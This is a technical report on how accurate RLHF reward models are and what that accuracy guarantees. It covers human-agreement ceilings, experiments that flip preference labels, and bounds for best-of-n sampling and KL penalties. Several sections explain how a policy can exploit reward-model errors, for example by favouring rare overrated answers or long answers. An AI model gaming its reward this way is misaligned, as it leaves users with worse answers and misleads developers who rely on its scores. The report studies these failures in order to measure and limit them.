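Other studies used different judges and different material. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured agreement among the labellers who judged summaries for an early RLHF system. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 online participants judge pairs from HH-RLHF and compared their choices with the existing labels. It also cites the 63% agreement that Anthropic, which made the dataset, found between its researchers and its annotators. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) had annotators judge legal answers by a rubric, and ran a double-blind check on 5% of its 1,331 pairs. In *Memory-Aware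 Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons twice, three days apart. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated designs. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) asked ten materials scientists and physicists which of two crystals had the flatter electronic band, meaning the one whose electron states were closer to equal in energy.

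| Study | Who is compared | Agreement | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okabe and colleagues | Two experts | 86.5% | 87–93% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Two annotators with a rubric | about 80% | 80–89% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two labellers | 72% | 72–83% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | One person, three days apart | 68% | 68–80% |
| Wu, citing the makers of HH-RLHF | Researcher and annotator | 63% | 63–75% |
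| Zhu and colleagues | Two designers | 58% | 58–69% |
| Wu | New participant and existing label | 56.1% | 56–67% |

The last column is this report's own calculation. It assumes that both labels come from the same population of judges, which is doubtful for the two HH-RLHF rows. The 58% for designers is converted from the average Kendall's tau that Zhu and colleagues report. The legal figure is based on about 67 pairs, so its margin of error is nearly 10 points, and the retest figure is no more precise.

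The retest is the most sobering row because it compares people's choices with their own earlier ones. When participants had first called one answer much better, they chose the same side again 73.9% of the time, and when they had called it slightly better, 58.6%. On four trials per participant, Wu also presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. They noticed only 9% of the swaps, which is another sign that people hold these preferences loosely.

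### Reward models beside these ceilings

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on human labels and measured their accuracy on held-out human labels as 79.3% for summaries, 76.0% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The summaries came from the same line of work as the 72% agreement between labellers, so their reward model matched the labels more often than a second labeller would have. Its accuracy is still within the range of 72% to 83%.

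The helpfulness and harmlessness pairs came from HH-RLHF. The 76.0% accuracy on them is slightly above the top of the range that the 63% agreement implies. The most likely reason is that annotators agreed with each other more than they agreed with Anthropic's researchers, and the reward model learned the annotators' habits.

Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on labels from an AI scored lower on the same human labels: 74.2%, 67.8% and 69.7%. (The policies they produced did not suffer accordingly.)

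Accuracies from 2026 are no higher, though they come from different and probably harder tasks. The model for research reports reached 65.7%, and its makers conclude that it closes most of the gap to the human ceiling. That conclusion is wrong if the real ceiling is near 83%. Zhu and colleagues' trained model reached 61.1%.

Zhu and colleagues compare that 61.1% with two ceilings of their own. The first is the average share of the five designers who voted with the majority, 74.1%. The second is the accuracy of an ideal model that is assumed to get every 5–0 and 4–1 vote right and half of the 3–2 votes, 76.7%. Both formulas can overstate the ceiling, because small panels produce lopsided votes by chance and each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. If the five designers had flipped coins, each formula would give 69%, although no model could beat 50%.

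If 2–2 ties count as half, each designer agrees with the majority of the other four 60% of the time in the same votes. The trained model therefore does about as well as one designer, which puts it roughly at human level rather than far below it. A model that has learned the consensus can beat any individual, so 60% is not a ceiling.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this circularity in emotion labelling by splitting each item's annotators into two groups. It calculates the ceiling from one group's labels and scores the classifier against the other's.

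### Estimating the flip rate without knowing the truth

Agreement mixes up two kinds of error: hesitation over close pairs, and plain slips that can happen on any pair, such as clicking the wrong button. Okabe and colleagues estimate the second kind alone. They start from the flip formula, with the Bradley-Terry probability $p$ of the recorded label in place of the accuracy:

$$q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

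Here $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate and $q$ is the probability of the label after flips. The flip rate can be estimated from pairs with a wide gap in score. Without flips, an answer that leads by 4 should lose 2% of the time. With 5% flips it loses 6.6% of the time, and with 20% flips it loses 21%. Hesitation causes fewer losses as the gap grows, but the loss rate never falls below the flip rate. Evenly matched pairs can't be used to estimate the flip rate, because at $p$ = 50%, $q$ is 50% whatever $\varepsilon$ is.

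The procedure runs as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into five parts and train the reward model on four of them, allowing for flips.
2. Freeze the reward model and compute its score gaps on the fifth part. Using the training pairs instead would understate the flip rate, because the model fits them almost perfectly.
3. On the held-out part, estimate the flip rate together with the scale of the scores, since the Bradley-Terry probabilities depend on that scale.
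4. Report the average estimate and a 95% interval.

Okabe and colleagues tested the estimator on 2,714 comparisons whose correct labels were known because a formula had assigned them. They reversed a known share of these labels at random.

| Labels reversed | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 27.8% |

The estimates rise with the true rate, and the intervals contained it in the last three cases. But the estimate at a true rate of 20% is almost 8 points too high, so using it to correct a measured accuracy of 70% would give 95% instead of 83%. The estimator also needs accurate score gaps. When Okabe and colleagues replaced theirs with a rougher approximation, every estimate came out about 20 points too high, including an estimate of 21% when no labels had been reversed. A reward model that is confidently wrong on some pairs would presumably also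 inflate the estimate, because its errors look like reversed labels.

For 3,504 real expert votes the estimate was 5%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%.

### Noise, disagreement and weak models

Low measured accuracy can come from noisy labels, from people who want different things, or from a reward model with too little data or capacity. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Noise in training labels slows learning but needn't limit the final accuracy against the truth. Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a Bradley-Terry reward model converges to the true reward as comparisons accumulate, even if each pair has only one noisy label. Noise in test labels puts a ceiling on measurable accuracy that more training data can't raise, but collecting several labels per test pair can. On the five gaps above, replacing each label with the majority of three raises the ceiling from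 75% to 81%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common label of three labellers raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

Dropping close pairs also raises the maximum measurable accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where people had judged one response much better than the other, because judgments of the remaining pairs were so unstable. An accuracy target on that subset is easier to reach, and reaching it is weak evidence of how well a model ranks close pairs.

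Collecting more labels doesn't remove real disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, asking a hundred people settles which answer is more popular. A reward model can then match the majority label every time, but its ranking will still be wrong for 40% of users. Only information about who is asking can raise its accuracy for individual users above 60%. A majority label hides this disagreement, so it is better to keep the votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists four public datasets with several labels per pair (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM) and trains on the share of votes for each answer.

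Repeated judgments can distinguish disagreement from noise. If people repeat their own choices much more often than they match each other's on the same pairs, they have different preferences. Okabe and colleagues used another method to test whether experts were making random errors around a numerical flatness score or following a criterion of their own. If departures from the score are independent, two experts who each depart from it on 20% of pairs should disagree with each other on 32%. Observed disagreement was below the rate predicted this way for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts.

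Experts could also disagree less than expected because they all err on the same hard pairs. Okabe and colleagues therefore compared experts within groups of similarly difficult pairs, and simulated experts who found some pairs hard but had no systematic tendency to vote against the score. The real shortfall in disagreement was 7.5 points, compared with 3.6 in the simulations, and none of the 400 simulations reached 7.5. The experts shared a criterion that the score did not capture, and their votes differed from the score 21% of the time, about four times the estimated flip rate.

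Zhu and colleagues looked for camps among their five designers by counting cycles in the majority votes. They found cycles no more often than among random raters, and concluded that there were no camps. That conclusion is too strong, because if the designers split into two camps with fixed, opposite rankings, the larger camp would win every comparison and there would be no cycles.

More data or a larger model can raise accuracy only up to the ceiling, and only if the data concern the right preferences. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL, a general model for images and text, scored 53.0%, 53.9% and 53.6% at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. A reward model trained on over 640,000 comparisons of other AI-generated images scored 54.3%. The 61.1% came from a small network trained on the designers' own votes.

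Better labels can matter as much. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on summaries labeled by the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and it reached 66.4% accuracy against human labels. With labels from the largest version, given the same prompt, the reward model reached 74.2%.

### Scores above the ceiling

The ceiling is the accuracy that a perfect predictor of the labels would reach, so a reward model that scores above it has not become better than human judgment. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings* treats such a score as a warning sign and gives three possible causes: the ceiling was underestimated, test annotations leaked into training, or the ceiling and the accuracy were measured differently. Zhu and colleagues similarly call any accuracy above 78% on their data suspect.

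If a reward model's measured accuracy exceeds the ceiling, the first check is whether the "ceiling" is actually an agreement rate, as the 79.3% on summaries would be. The next checks are the sampling error of both numbers and whether they refer to the same pairs and the same kind of label, since accuracy against majority votes can exceed the ceiling for single labels. If these checks don't explain the excess, leakage is the most likely explanation, and a search for test prompts in the training data should come before any claim about the reward model.

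## Training experiments: reaching a target accuracy through the preference data

Adding noise to a known reward can hit a target accuracy almost exactly, but the errors are artificial. The errors of a reward model trained on preference labels are closer to what developers face in practice. However, a builder can only change the training, usually the share of reversed labels, and then measure the resulting accuracy.

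### Flipping labels and interpolating

The usual procedure takes a few rounds of training:

1. Set aside test pairs, one per prompt, and never flip their labels.
2. Shuffle the training pairs. For a flip rate of 10%, reverse the labels of the first 10%. For 20%, reverse the first 20%, and so on. Neighbouring flip rates then share most of their reversed labels, which makes the curve smoother.
3. Train a copy of the same starting model at each flip rate and keep everything else fixed. Repeat with several random seeds, each with its own shuffle.
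4. Average the test accuracy over the seeds, plot it against the flip rate, and find where the curve crosses the target.
5. Train several new copies at that flip rate, keep the one closest to the target, and measure it again on fresh pairs.

The last step is needed because an experiment uses one reward model rather than an average of several. If copies trained at the same flip rate have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of five copies is known to within about half a point, but any single copy could be 2 points off.

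### Why flipping 30% of labels doesn't cause 30% errors

Randomly flipping fewer than half of all preference labels weakens the annotators' majority preference in each pair but does not reverse it. With unlimited data, a reward model would therefore learn the same ranking from the flipped labels as from the clean ones.

Real datasets are limited, and usually have one label per pair. But a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs. Imagine that it ranks each new pair by a majority vote of the most similar training pairs, whose labels would all be right if nobody had flipped any. Its error rate would be:

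| Training pairs that vote | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| 5 | 1% | 16% | 41% |
| 25 | 0% | 2% | 31% |
| 101 | 0% | 0% | 16% |

Only a model that copies a single label has an error rate equal to the flip rate. Neural networks use the same parameters for similar pairs, which has roughly the effect of taking a vote among those pairs' labels.

Flipping labels therefore mainly increases the amount of data needed. To make up for a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a builder needs at least $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. So when data are plentiful, accuracy should stay almost flat at low flip rates and then drop steeply as the rate approaches 50%.

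### How much accuracy random flips cost

Wu measured this curve on HH-RLHF, using 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. He trained two models: DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters and five seeds per flip rate, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion parameters and three seeds. Each saw the training data once. For DeBERTa, the accuracy losses were:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of the lead over chance lost |
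|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% |

The last column assumes that accuracy at 50% flips is exactly chance, which puts the clean accuracy at about 67%. Flipping about 25% of the labels gives a reward model 3.5 points less accurate than the clean one. For a loss of 10 points, a straight line between the last two rows gives a flip rate of 38%, but the right rate is probably higher because the curve gets steeper toward 50%. Anyone aiming for a loss near 10 points should train extra copies at 35%, 40% and 45%.

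The labels already contained errors before these flips. Wu estimates the existing error rate at 10–15%, based on the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. That seems too low, because this agreement implies an accuracy ceiling of 63–75%, and so an error rate of at least 25%. Flipping 30% of the labels would then raise the total error rate from about 25% to 40%.

A second experiment gives a similar curve. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels, which also record how much better one answer is, and replaces some or all of the labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, fell from 84.3% with clean labels to 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2% with all random. About half of random labels still favor the better answer, so making half the labels random is equivalent to flipping roughly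 25% of them. At that level, the lead over chance shrank by a quarter, compared with about a fifth for DeBERTa at the same flip rate.

Accuracy fell unevenly across kinds of prompt. As the share of random labels rose from a quarter to half, accuracy on safety prompts fell from 88.5% to 87.8%, while accuracy on another category fell 10 points. A flip rate that brings average accuracy to a target can therefore leave accuracy on some kinds of prompt far above or below that target.

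### Smaller margins and reshuffled pairs

Wu emphasises a different measure, the average margin by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one. In fitted curves, this margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. At 16.3%, DeBERTa had lost only about 2 points of accuracy.

Most of that shrinkage comes from minimising the loss on flipped labels. If 88% of people prefer one answer to another, a perfect reward model gives it a lead of 2. After 16.3% of labels are flipped, only 76% of them favour that answer, so the lead that fits them best is 1.1. By the same arithmetic, a lead of 4 shrinks to 1.6. The ranking is still perfect, but policy gradient training depends on the size of the scores, so an experimenter should rescale them before comparing reward models trained at different flip rates.

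More worryingly, two reward models less than a point apart in accuracy can disagree on a ninth of all pairs. Wu reports a "preference flip rate", which appears to be the share of test pairs that a model orders differently from the clean model, of 11.3% at 10% flips and 20.4% at 30%. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% flips, the flipped model must have lost about 6% of pairs that the clean model got right and gained about 5% that the clean model got wrong. Not all of this disagreement comes from the flips, since two clean models with different seeds would presumably also disagree on some pairs.

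The flips also made the reward model rely more on answer length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.22 at 10% flips and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% flips, where the labels carry no information, the rank correlation was 0.39. Random label flips therefore produce systematic errors in the scores. The network seems to rely more on simple features as the evidence for subtler ones weakens.

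A developer probably couldn't notice such damage from accuracy alone if 10% of the labels were flipped. On 8,552 test pairs, a single accuracy measurement has a margin of error of 1 point, so a loss of 0.9 points is easy to miss. It works better to compare a model trained on flipped labels with a clean one, pair by pair. Wu detected 10% flips in 64% of such comparisons and 20% flips in all of them. But this method requires a clean model, which an experimenter has and a developer who bought noisy labels doesn't.

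### Flipping close pairs or clear ones

Wu then flipped 30% of the labels again, this time choosing either the pairs with the highest margins ("easy" pairs) or those with the lowest ("hard" pairs). Flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while flipping the easy ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa's disagreement with the clean model was 40% after hard flips and 23% after easy flips, compared with 44% after random flips of half the labels.

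This result is surprising because simple arithmetic suggests the opposite. The test set from the ceiling calculation has five true gaps from 0.2 to 4, and 75% of its labels favour the better answer. Labels at the smallest gap are already nearly random, so reversing all of them only lowers the share of correct labels from 75% to 73%. Reversing all the labels at the widest gap lowers it to 56%.

Wu attributes the result to close pairs providing most of the learning signal. That is true of clean data, where the model soon ranks the clear pairs correctly and they stop contributing much. But when a clear pair's label is reversed, the model strongly disagrees with the label, and the loss produces its largest gradients on such pairs. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it to reach a target accuracy.

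### Best-of-64 with flipped reward models

Wu also tested how the flips affect best-of-n. He generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts with a small language model, Gemma-3n-E4B. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from up to 64 of these, and the clean reward model, serving as the true reward, scored the selected answer.

Picking with the clean reward model raised the true score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose. At 50% flips, picking with the reward model was effectively no better than picking at random, although the model's own score for the picked answer kept rising with n.

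That rise is guaranteed, because the highest of 64 numbers is on average higher than the highest of 32, whatever the numbers measure. A rising proxy score under best-of-n is therefore not evidence of improvement or of a problem.

At 50% flips, the most striking case, accuracy is at chance, so any test would catch the damage that Wu describes as undetectable by ordinary accuracy. The clean model, which served as the truth, has a length bias of its own, so this test counts long answers that it overrates as good. The clean model's gain of 0.335 is measured by its own standard, and people might see a smaller improvement.

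### Errors that depend on the true gap

Uniform flips are simple, but real annotators make more mistakes on close pairs. Sun and colleagues simulated such annotators using a stand-in for the true reward. For a pair whose true rewards differ by $\Delta r$, the label is right with probability $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)$, where $\beta$ is the annotator's skill. As they raised $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10, the share of wrong labels fell from 38% to 5%.

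A builder can set the total error rate by choosing $\beta$. For normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $s$, the ceilings given earlier imply that $\beta = 1/s$ makes 27.5% of labels wrong and $\beta = 2.24/s$ makes 16% wrong. For other distributions, the builder can find the $\beta$ that gives the target error rate with a quick search on the training pairs.

Under this scheme the majority preference is again correct for every pair, but the wrong labels are concentrated on close pairs. At an average error rate of 25% across the five gaps above, 45% of labels are wrong at the smallest gap and 2% at the widest, whereas uniform flips make 25% wrong at every gap. Because labels on clear pairs stay reliable, a reward model trained this way should make most of its mistakes on close pairs. Its scores also keep their normal scale, because the Bradley-Terry model already accounts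 for errors of this kind.

Sun and colleagues measured the true gain from best-of-500 sampling, using 40,000 labels for each reward model, but didn't report the models' resulting accuracies. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, while the paper's proposed ordinary classifiers lost less when more were wrong. The effect of a given error rate also depends on the training objective, so a flip rate calibrated for one objective shouldn't be reused for another.

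### Errors that depend on features of the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made the flips depend on features such as the length of the answers. Their method has three steps:

1. Build a logistic model with random weights that turns the features of a pair into a flip probability.
2. Adjust the weights until the desired share of training pairs, say 20%, has a flip probability above 0.8. The loss for this step is the squared difference between the desired share and the actual share.
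3. Reverse the labels of all pairs above 0.8 and leave the others alone.

(Sorting the pairs by flip probability and reversing the top 20% would fix the total exactly, with no adjustment of weights.)

They trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO policy still implies a reward: the more a policy has raised the probability of an answer compared with the starting model, the higher that answer's implicit reward. Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy of this implicit reward on clean test pairs. With Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the results were:

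| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback | HH_Golden |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 58.6% |

HH_Golden is a dataset whose chosen and rejected answers differ so much that almost any model can tell them apart. Beyond the first 10%, flipping another 10% of its labels lowers accuracy by 10 to 15 points. With 30% flipped, the model loses about half of its accuracy above chance on HH_Golden and 70% of it on UltraFeedback. DeBERTa lost only 26% at the same rate of uniform flips. The models, datasets and training methods all differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is large and has a plausible cause.

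Here, every label is reversed in the region where the flip probability exceeds 0.8, so a model that learns well will rank those pairs backwards. Uniform flips, by contrast, leave most labels unchanged among every kind of pair. If the model learns the reversed region as thoroughly as the rest, its accuracy on clean test pairs should equal that of a model trained without flips and tested on labels with the same share reversed at random. At 30% flips, this gives 57% for UltraFeedback and 70% for HH_Golden, compared with measured values of 55% and 73%.

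Feature-dependent flips give an experimenter a wide and fairly even range of accuracies, without the steep drop near 50%. But the reward model's mistakes then follow a rule, such as ranking pairs of long answers backwards, and a policy could learn to exploit that rule.

The damage is also partly reversible. Xu and colleagues propose a modified loss that estimates each pair's flip probability while the policy trains. With this loss, accuracy on HH_Golden stayed at 98% or higher at every flip rate, and accuracy on UltraFeedback was 71% with 40% of pairs flipped. The method can detect flips only after the policy has learned some of the true preferences, so it starts with a warm-up that fits the flip estimator alone, using what the policy has learned early in training. In an ablation on HH_Golden with 20% of pairs flipped, accuracy fell from 97–99% to 77–85% without the warm-up.

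### More comparisons and better ones

Flipping labels can only lower accuracy. If the best reward model a builder can train on clean labels is 70% accurate, no flip rate will bring it to 75%. The builder first has to train a reward model that exceeds the target accuracy, which takes more or better data, or a stronger starting model.

More preference data improves the trained policy, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They found that the gain in true reward from optimising against these models grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, provided the policy may move far enough from its starting point. At that rate, going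 from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 25%.

Their explanation is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and, assuming the rewards of different answers are independent, the data contain no information about any others. A policy can at most pick the best of those answers, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The same curve fits all three model sizes, with clean labels and with Bradley-Terry noise.

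This law describes the gain, not accuracy. If 3,000 comparisons gave 65% accuracy, and the earlier relationship between accuracy and best-of-n gain under independent normal errors held here, 300,000 comparisons would give about 69%.

Adding preference pairs indiscriminately may not help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on a curated mixture scored at least as high on benchmarks as one trained on nearly all popular open preference datasets together, or on any one of them alone.

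The choice of pairs to label matters too. Sun and colleagues scored ten answers per prompt with the true reward and labelled only the middle two. Reward models trained on these similar answers often failed to improve the results of best-of-500 sampling. Comparing answers to different prompts fixed much of this problem, but it helped less when the two answers to each prompt differed widely in quality.

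### Larger models, checkpoints and on-policy pairs

Larger models seem to resist flips better. On UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped according to features, Xu and colleagues measured DPO accuracies of 58.6% for Pythia-1B, 71.4% for Mistral-7B and 73.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. At 40% flips, they were 51.9%, 62.1% and 65.0%. Gemma's margins also withstood twice as many flips as DeBERTa's. But in both comparisons the larger models are also newer or of a different design, so size may not explain all of the difference. To isolate size, a builder would have to use several sizes from one model family, as Aouad and colleagues did.

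Saving checkpoints, which are copies of a model made during training, takes the least compute of any way to get a range of accuracies, because one training run produces all of them. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained each reward model for simulated robots until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out pairs with perfect labels. Their target was a minimum, but an experimenter who wants exactly 75% can save checkpoints often and keep the closest one. Later checkpoints are usually more accurate until the model starts memorising wrong labels, after which more training lowers its accuracy on correctly labelled pairs.

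Razin and colleagues varied the share of on-policy pairs in the training data, which changed on-policy and off-policy accuracy by different amounts. Changing this share can raise accuracy on the policy's own answers while lowering it on a benchmark, so a builder using this method has to decide first which accuracy to target.

### The same accuracy with different errors

Suppose a builder wants a reward model with 63% accuracy, and the best one reaches 67%. Almost any of these methods could supply it, but each would probably leave different mistakes:

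| Method | Direction | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform flips | Only lowers | Close pairs, and a stronger length bias |
| Flips that depend on the true gap | Only lowers | Close pairs |
| Flips that depend on features | Only lowers | Whole kinds of answer ranked backwards |
| Number of comparisons | Both | Rare kinds of prompt |
| Model size | Both | Distinctions too subtle for a small model |
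| Earlier checkpoint | Usually lowers | Whatever the model learns last |
| Share of on-policy pairs | Both | Answers unlike those in the training data |

Only the length bias under uniform flips was measured directly. The backwards ranking is inferred from the accuracies on UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, and the other entries are expectations.

Changing only the flip rate therefore changes both the number of errors the reward model makes and their kind. If policies get worse as accuracy falls from 67% to 63%, the cause may be the lower accuracy or the length bias that came with it. One way to tell is to build two 63% models, one by flipping labels and the other by training on fewer clean pairs, and train a policy with each. If these two policies differ about as much as policies trained with 63% and 67% models, accuracy alone doesn't explain the result.

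## Proofs: what a given accuracy does and does not guarantee

A reward model can have 99.8% accuracy and still give the worst answer the highest score. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 different answers to a prompt, equally often, and the reward model scores the worst one highest but ranks the other 999 correctly. Of the 499,500 pairs, it misorders only the 999 that include the worst answer, so its accuracy is 99.8%.

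How much harm this does depends on how hard one optimises. In the table, true reward rises in equal steps from 0 for the worst answer to 1 for the best.

| n in best-of-n | Chance of returning the worst answer | Mean true reward | Mean with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 1.00 |

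At n = 16 draws, the mistake barely worsens the results. Beyond about 30 draws, more sampling makes the results worse, and from about 700 draws onward, a random answer would be better.

For policy training, the size of the wrong score matters too. The idealised policy from the noise calculations multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the other 999 scores equal the true rewards. Accuracy is 99.8% whether the worst answer scores 1.001, just above the best one, or 10. But the policy gives that answer 0.16% of the time in the first case and 93% of the time in the second.

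### From average error to regret

Accuracy is an average over pairs, so errors on rare answers hardly affect it. If the reward model badly overrates a share $p$ of the policy's answers, they appear in only about $2p$ of pairs. If $p$ is one in a billion, no realistic test set would contain any. But a policy can learn to give such answers 10% of the time at a KL divergence of only 1.7 nats, slightly less than the 1.8 of best-of-16. A reward model can therefore have a tiny error on the distribution it was trained on and still lead to high regret.

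How high would accuracy have to be to rule this out? To put the k-th best answer on top, a reward model must misorder at least $k-1$ pairs. With equally likely answers, a model of accuracy $a$ can therefore rank the worst one first as soon as there are

$$N \ge \frac{2}{1-a}$$

answers. That is 8 answers at 75% accuracy, 20 at 90% and 200 at 99%. For 1,000 answers, an accuracy of 99.99% guarantees only that the top-scoring answer is among the best 50. A language model can write vastly more than 1,000 answers, so in practice no accuracy short of 100% guarantees anything about the top one.

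A builder can get a guarantee by limiting how much more likely training can make any answer. If no answer becomes more than $M$ times as likely as before, the policy gives overrated answers at most $Mp$ of the time. A KL penalty doesn't impose this limit, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the change over all answers. In the one-in-a-billion example, the overrated answers became 100 million times as likely.

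If a reward model's error is small on every answer, that also limits how far the policy that maximises its score can fall short of the best policy. When each score is within $\delta$ of the true reward, the shortfall in true reward is at most $2\delta$. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that in tasks with many steps, changing the reward by at most $\delta$ changes the best achievable value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one.

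The policy itself can still change completely. If two answers have true rewards of 0.90 and 0.89, errors of 0.006 in opposite directions reverse their order, and a policy that always gives the top answer switches from one to the other. The switch lowers the true reward by only 0.01, but Xu points out that rewards often leave out things people care about. Two answers may tie on a reward for correctness while one contains fabricated reasoning. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes the policy change smoothly with the reward but somewhat reduces performance.

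A reward model can have low accuracy even when all its errors are small. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) constructs a case in which one answer is excellent and all the others nearly tie. Suppose the near-ties make up 90% of what the policy writes. Shifting each score up or down at random by a tiny amount misorders a quarter of the pairs among them, which is about 20% of all pairs. This reward model is 80% accurate, yet choosing answers with it loses almost no quality, while the 99.8% model can return the worst answer.

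### Guarantees for best-of-n

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. For any n answers the policy produces, the proxy reward and the true reward rank the same one highest, so no selection rule can do better.

Sriraman and Block extend the analysis to imperfect models. Their pairwise error $\varepsilon$ is the share of answer pairs drawn from the original policy that the reward model misorders. Without ties, $\varepsilon$ is one minus the accuracy. A pair counts as half an error if its answers tie under either the true reward or the reward model, but not both. They measure the selected answer by its win rate, the chance that it has a higher true reward than a fresh answer from the original policy.

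Best-of-n can only return an answer it has drawn, so it makes any answer at most n times as likely as before. When its winner is compared with a fresh answer, the reward model therefore misorders the two with probability at most $n\varepsilon$. For the 1,000 answers and n = 16, this bound is 3.2%, and the actual probability is 1.7%.

The full theorem compares best-of-n with any policy $\pi^*$ that one might hope to match:

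$$\text{win rate}(\pi^*) - \text{win rate}(\text{best-of-}n) \;\lesssim\; n\,\varepsilon \log\frac1\varepsilon \;+\; \mathcal{E}_{n/\log(1/\varepsilon)}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original policy, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The $\mathcal{E}$ term measures how much $\pi^*$ relies on answers too rare to turn up in $n$ draws. It is zero if $\pi^*$ makes no answer more than $n/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times as likely as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. Drawing more answers shrinks this term but increases the damage from ranking errors, so the best $n$ balances the two effects. Sriraman and Block prove that when $n$ is well chosen, no other way of selecting from the samples has a better worst-case guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor.

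At the accuracies builders reach, though, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With 75% accuracy, the bound $n\varepsilon$ reaches 1 at n = 4, where it rules nothing out because no win rate can fall by more than 1. Keeping $n\varepsilon$ below 10% for best-of-16 would take 99.4% accuracy. The bound is this weak because the theorem has to cover the worst possible arrangement of errors. Independent normal errors do much less harm, and with them a 75% accurate model keeps 71% of the gain at every n.

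The theorem also doesn't extend to expected true reward. Sriraman and Block prove that no bound on expected true reward based on the same two quantities can hold for every problem. Misordering a pair lowers the number of wins by at most one, however bad the worse answer is. If the worst of the 1,000 answers has a true reward of −1,000 instead of 0, perhaps because it gives dangerous medical advice, accuracy and win rate stay the same, but the expected true reward of best-of-16 drops from 0.93 to about −15.

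Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is usually the more natural goal, since reward models learn from comparisons and nobody observes a numerical true reward. That seems reasonable when a bad answer is only disappointing. But a developer worried about rare disasters needs a measure that reflects how bad they are.

They also propose a variant of best-of-n that draws n answers and picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction $1/M$ of them. The damage from ranking errors is then at most about $M\varepsilon$, however large n is. With 1,000 draws and $M = 16$, it picks from the top 63 answers. It returns the worst answer 1.6% of the time, and the mean true reward is 0.95, compared with 0.37 for ordinary best-of-1,000.

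### Errors with heavy tails

Developers use a KL penalty to stop policies from exploiting errors in the reward model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward model's score as the true reward plus an error. They prove that the penalty can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

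For a heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the chance of exceeding it to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average. Take $c = 10$, and compare an error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ (heavy-tailed) with one that exceeds it with probability $e^{-x}$ (light-tailed):

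| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

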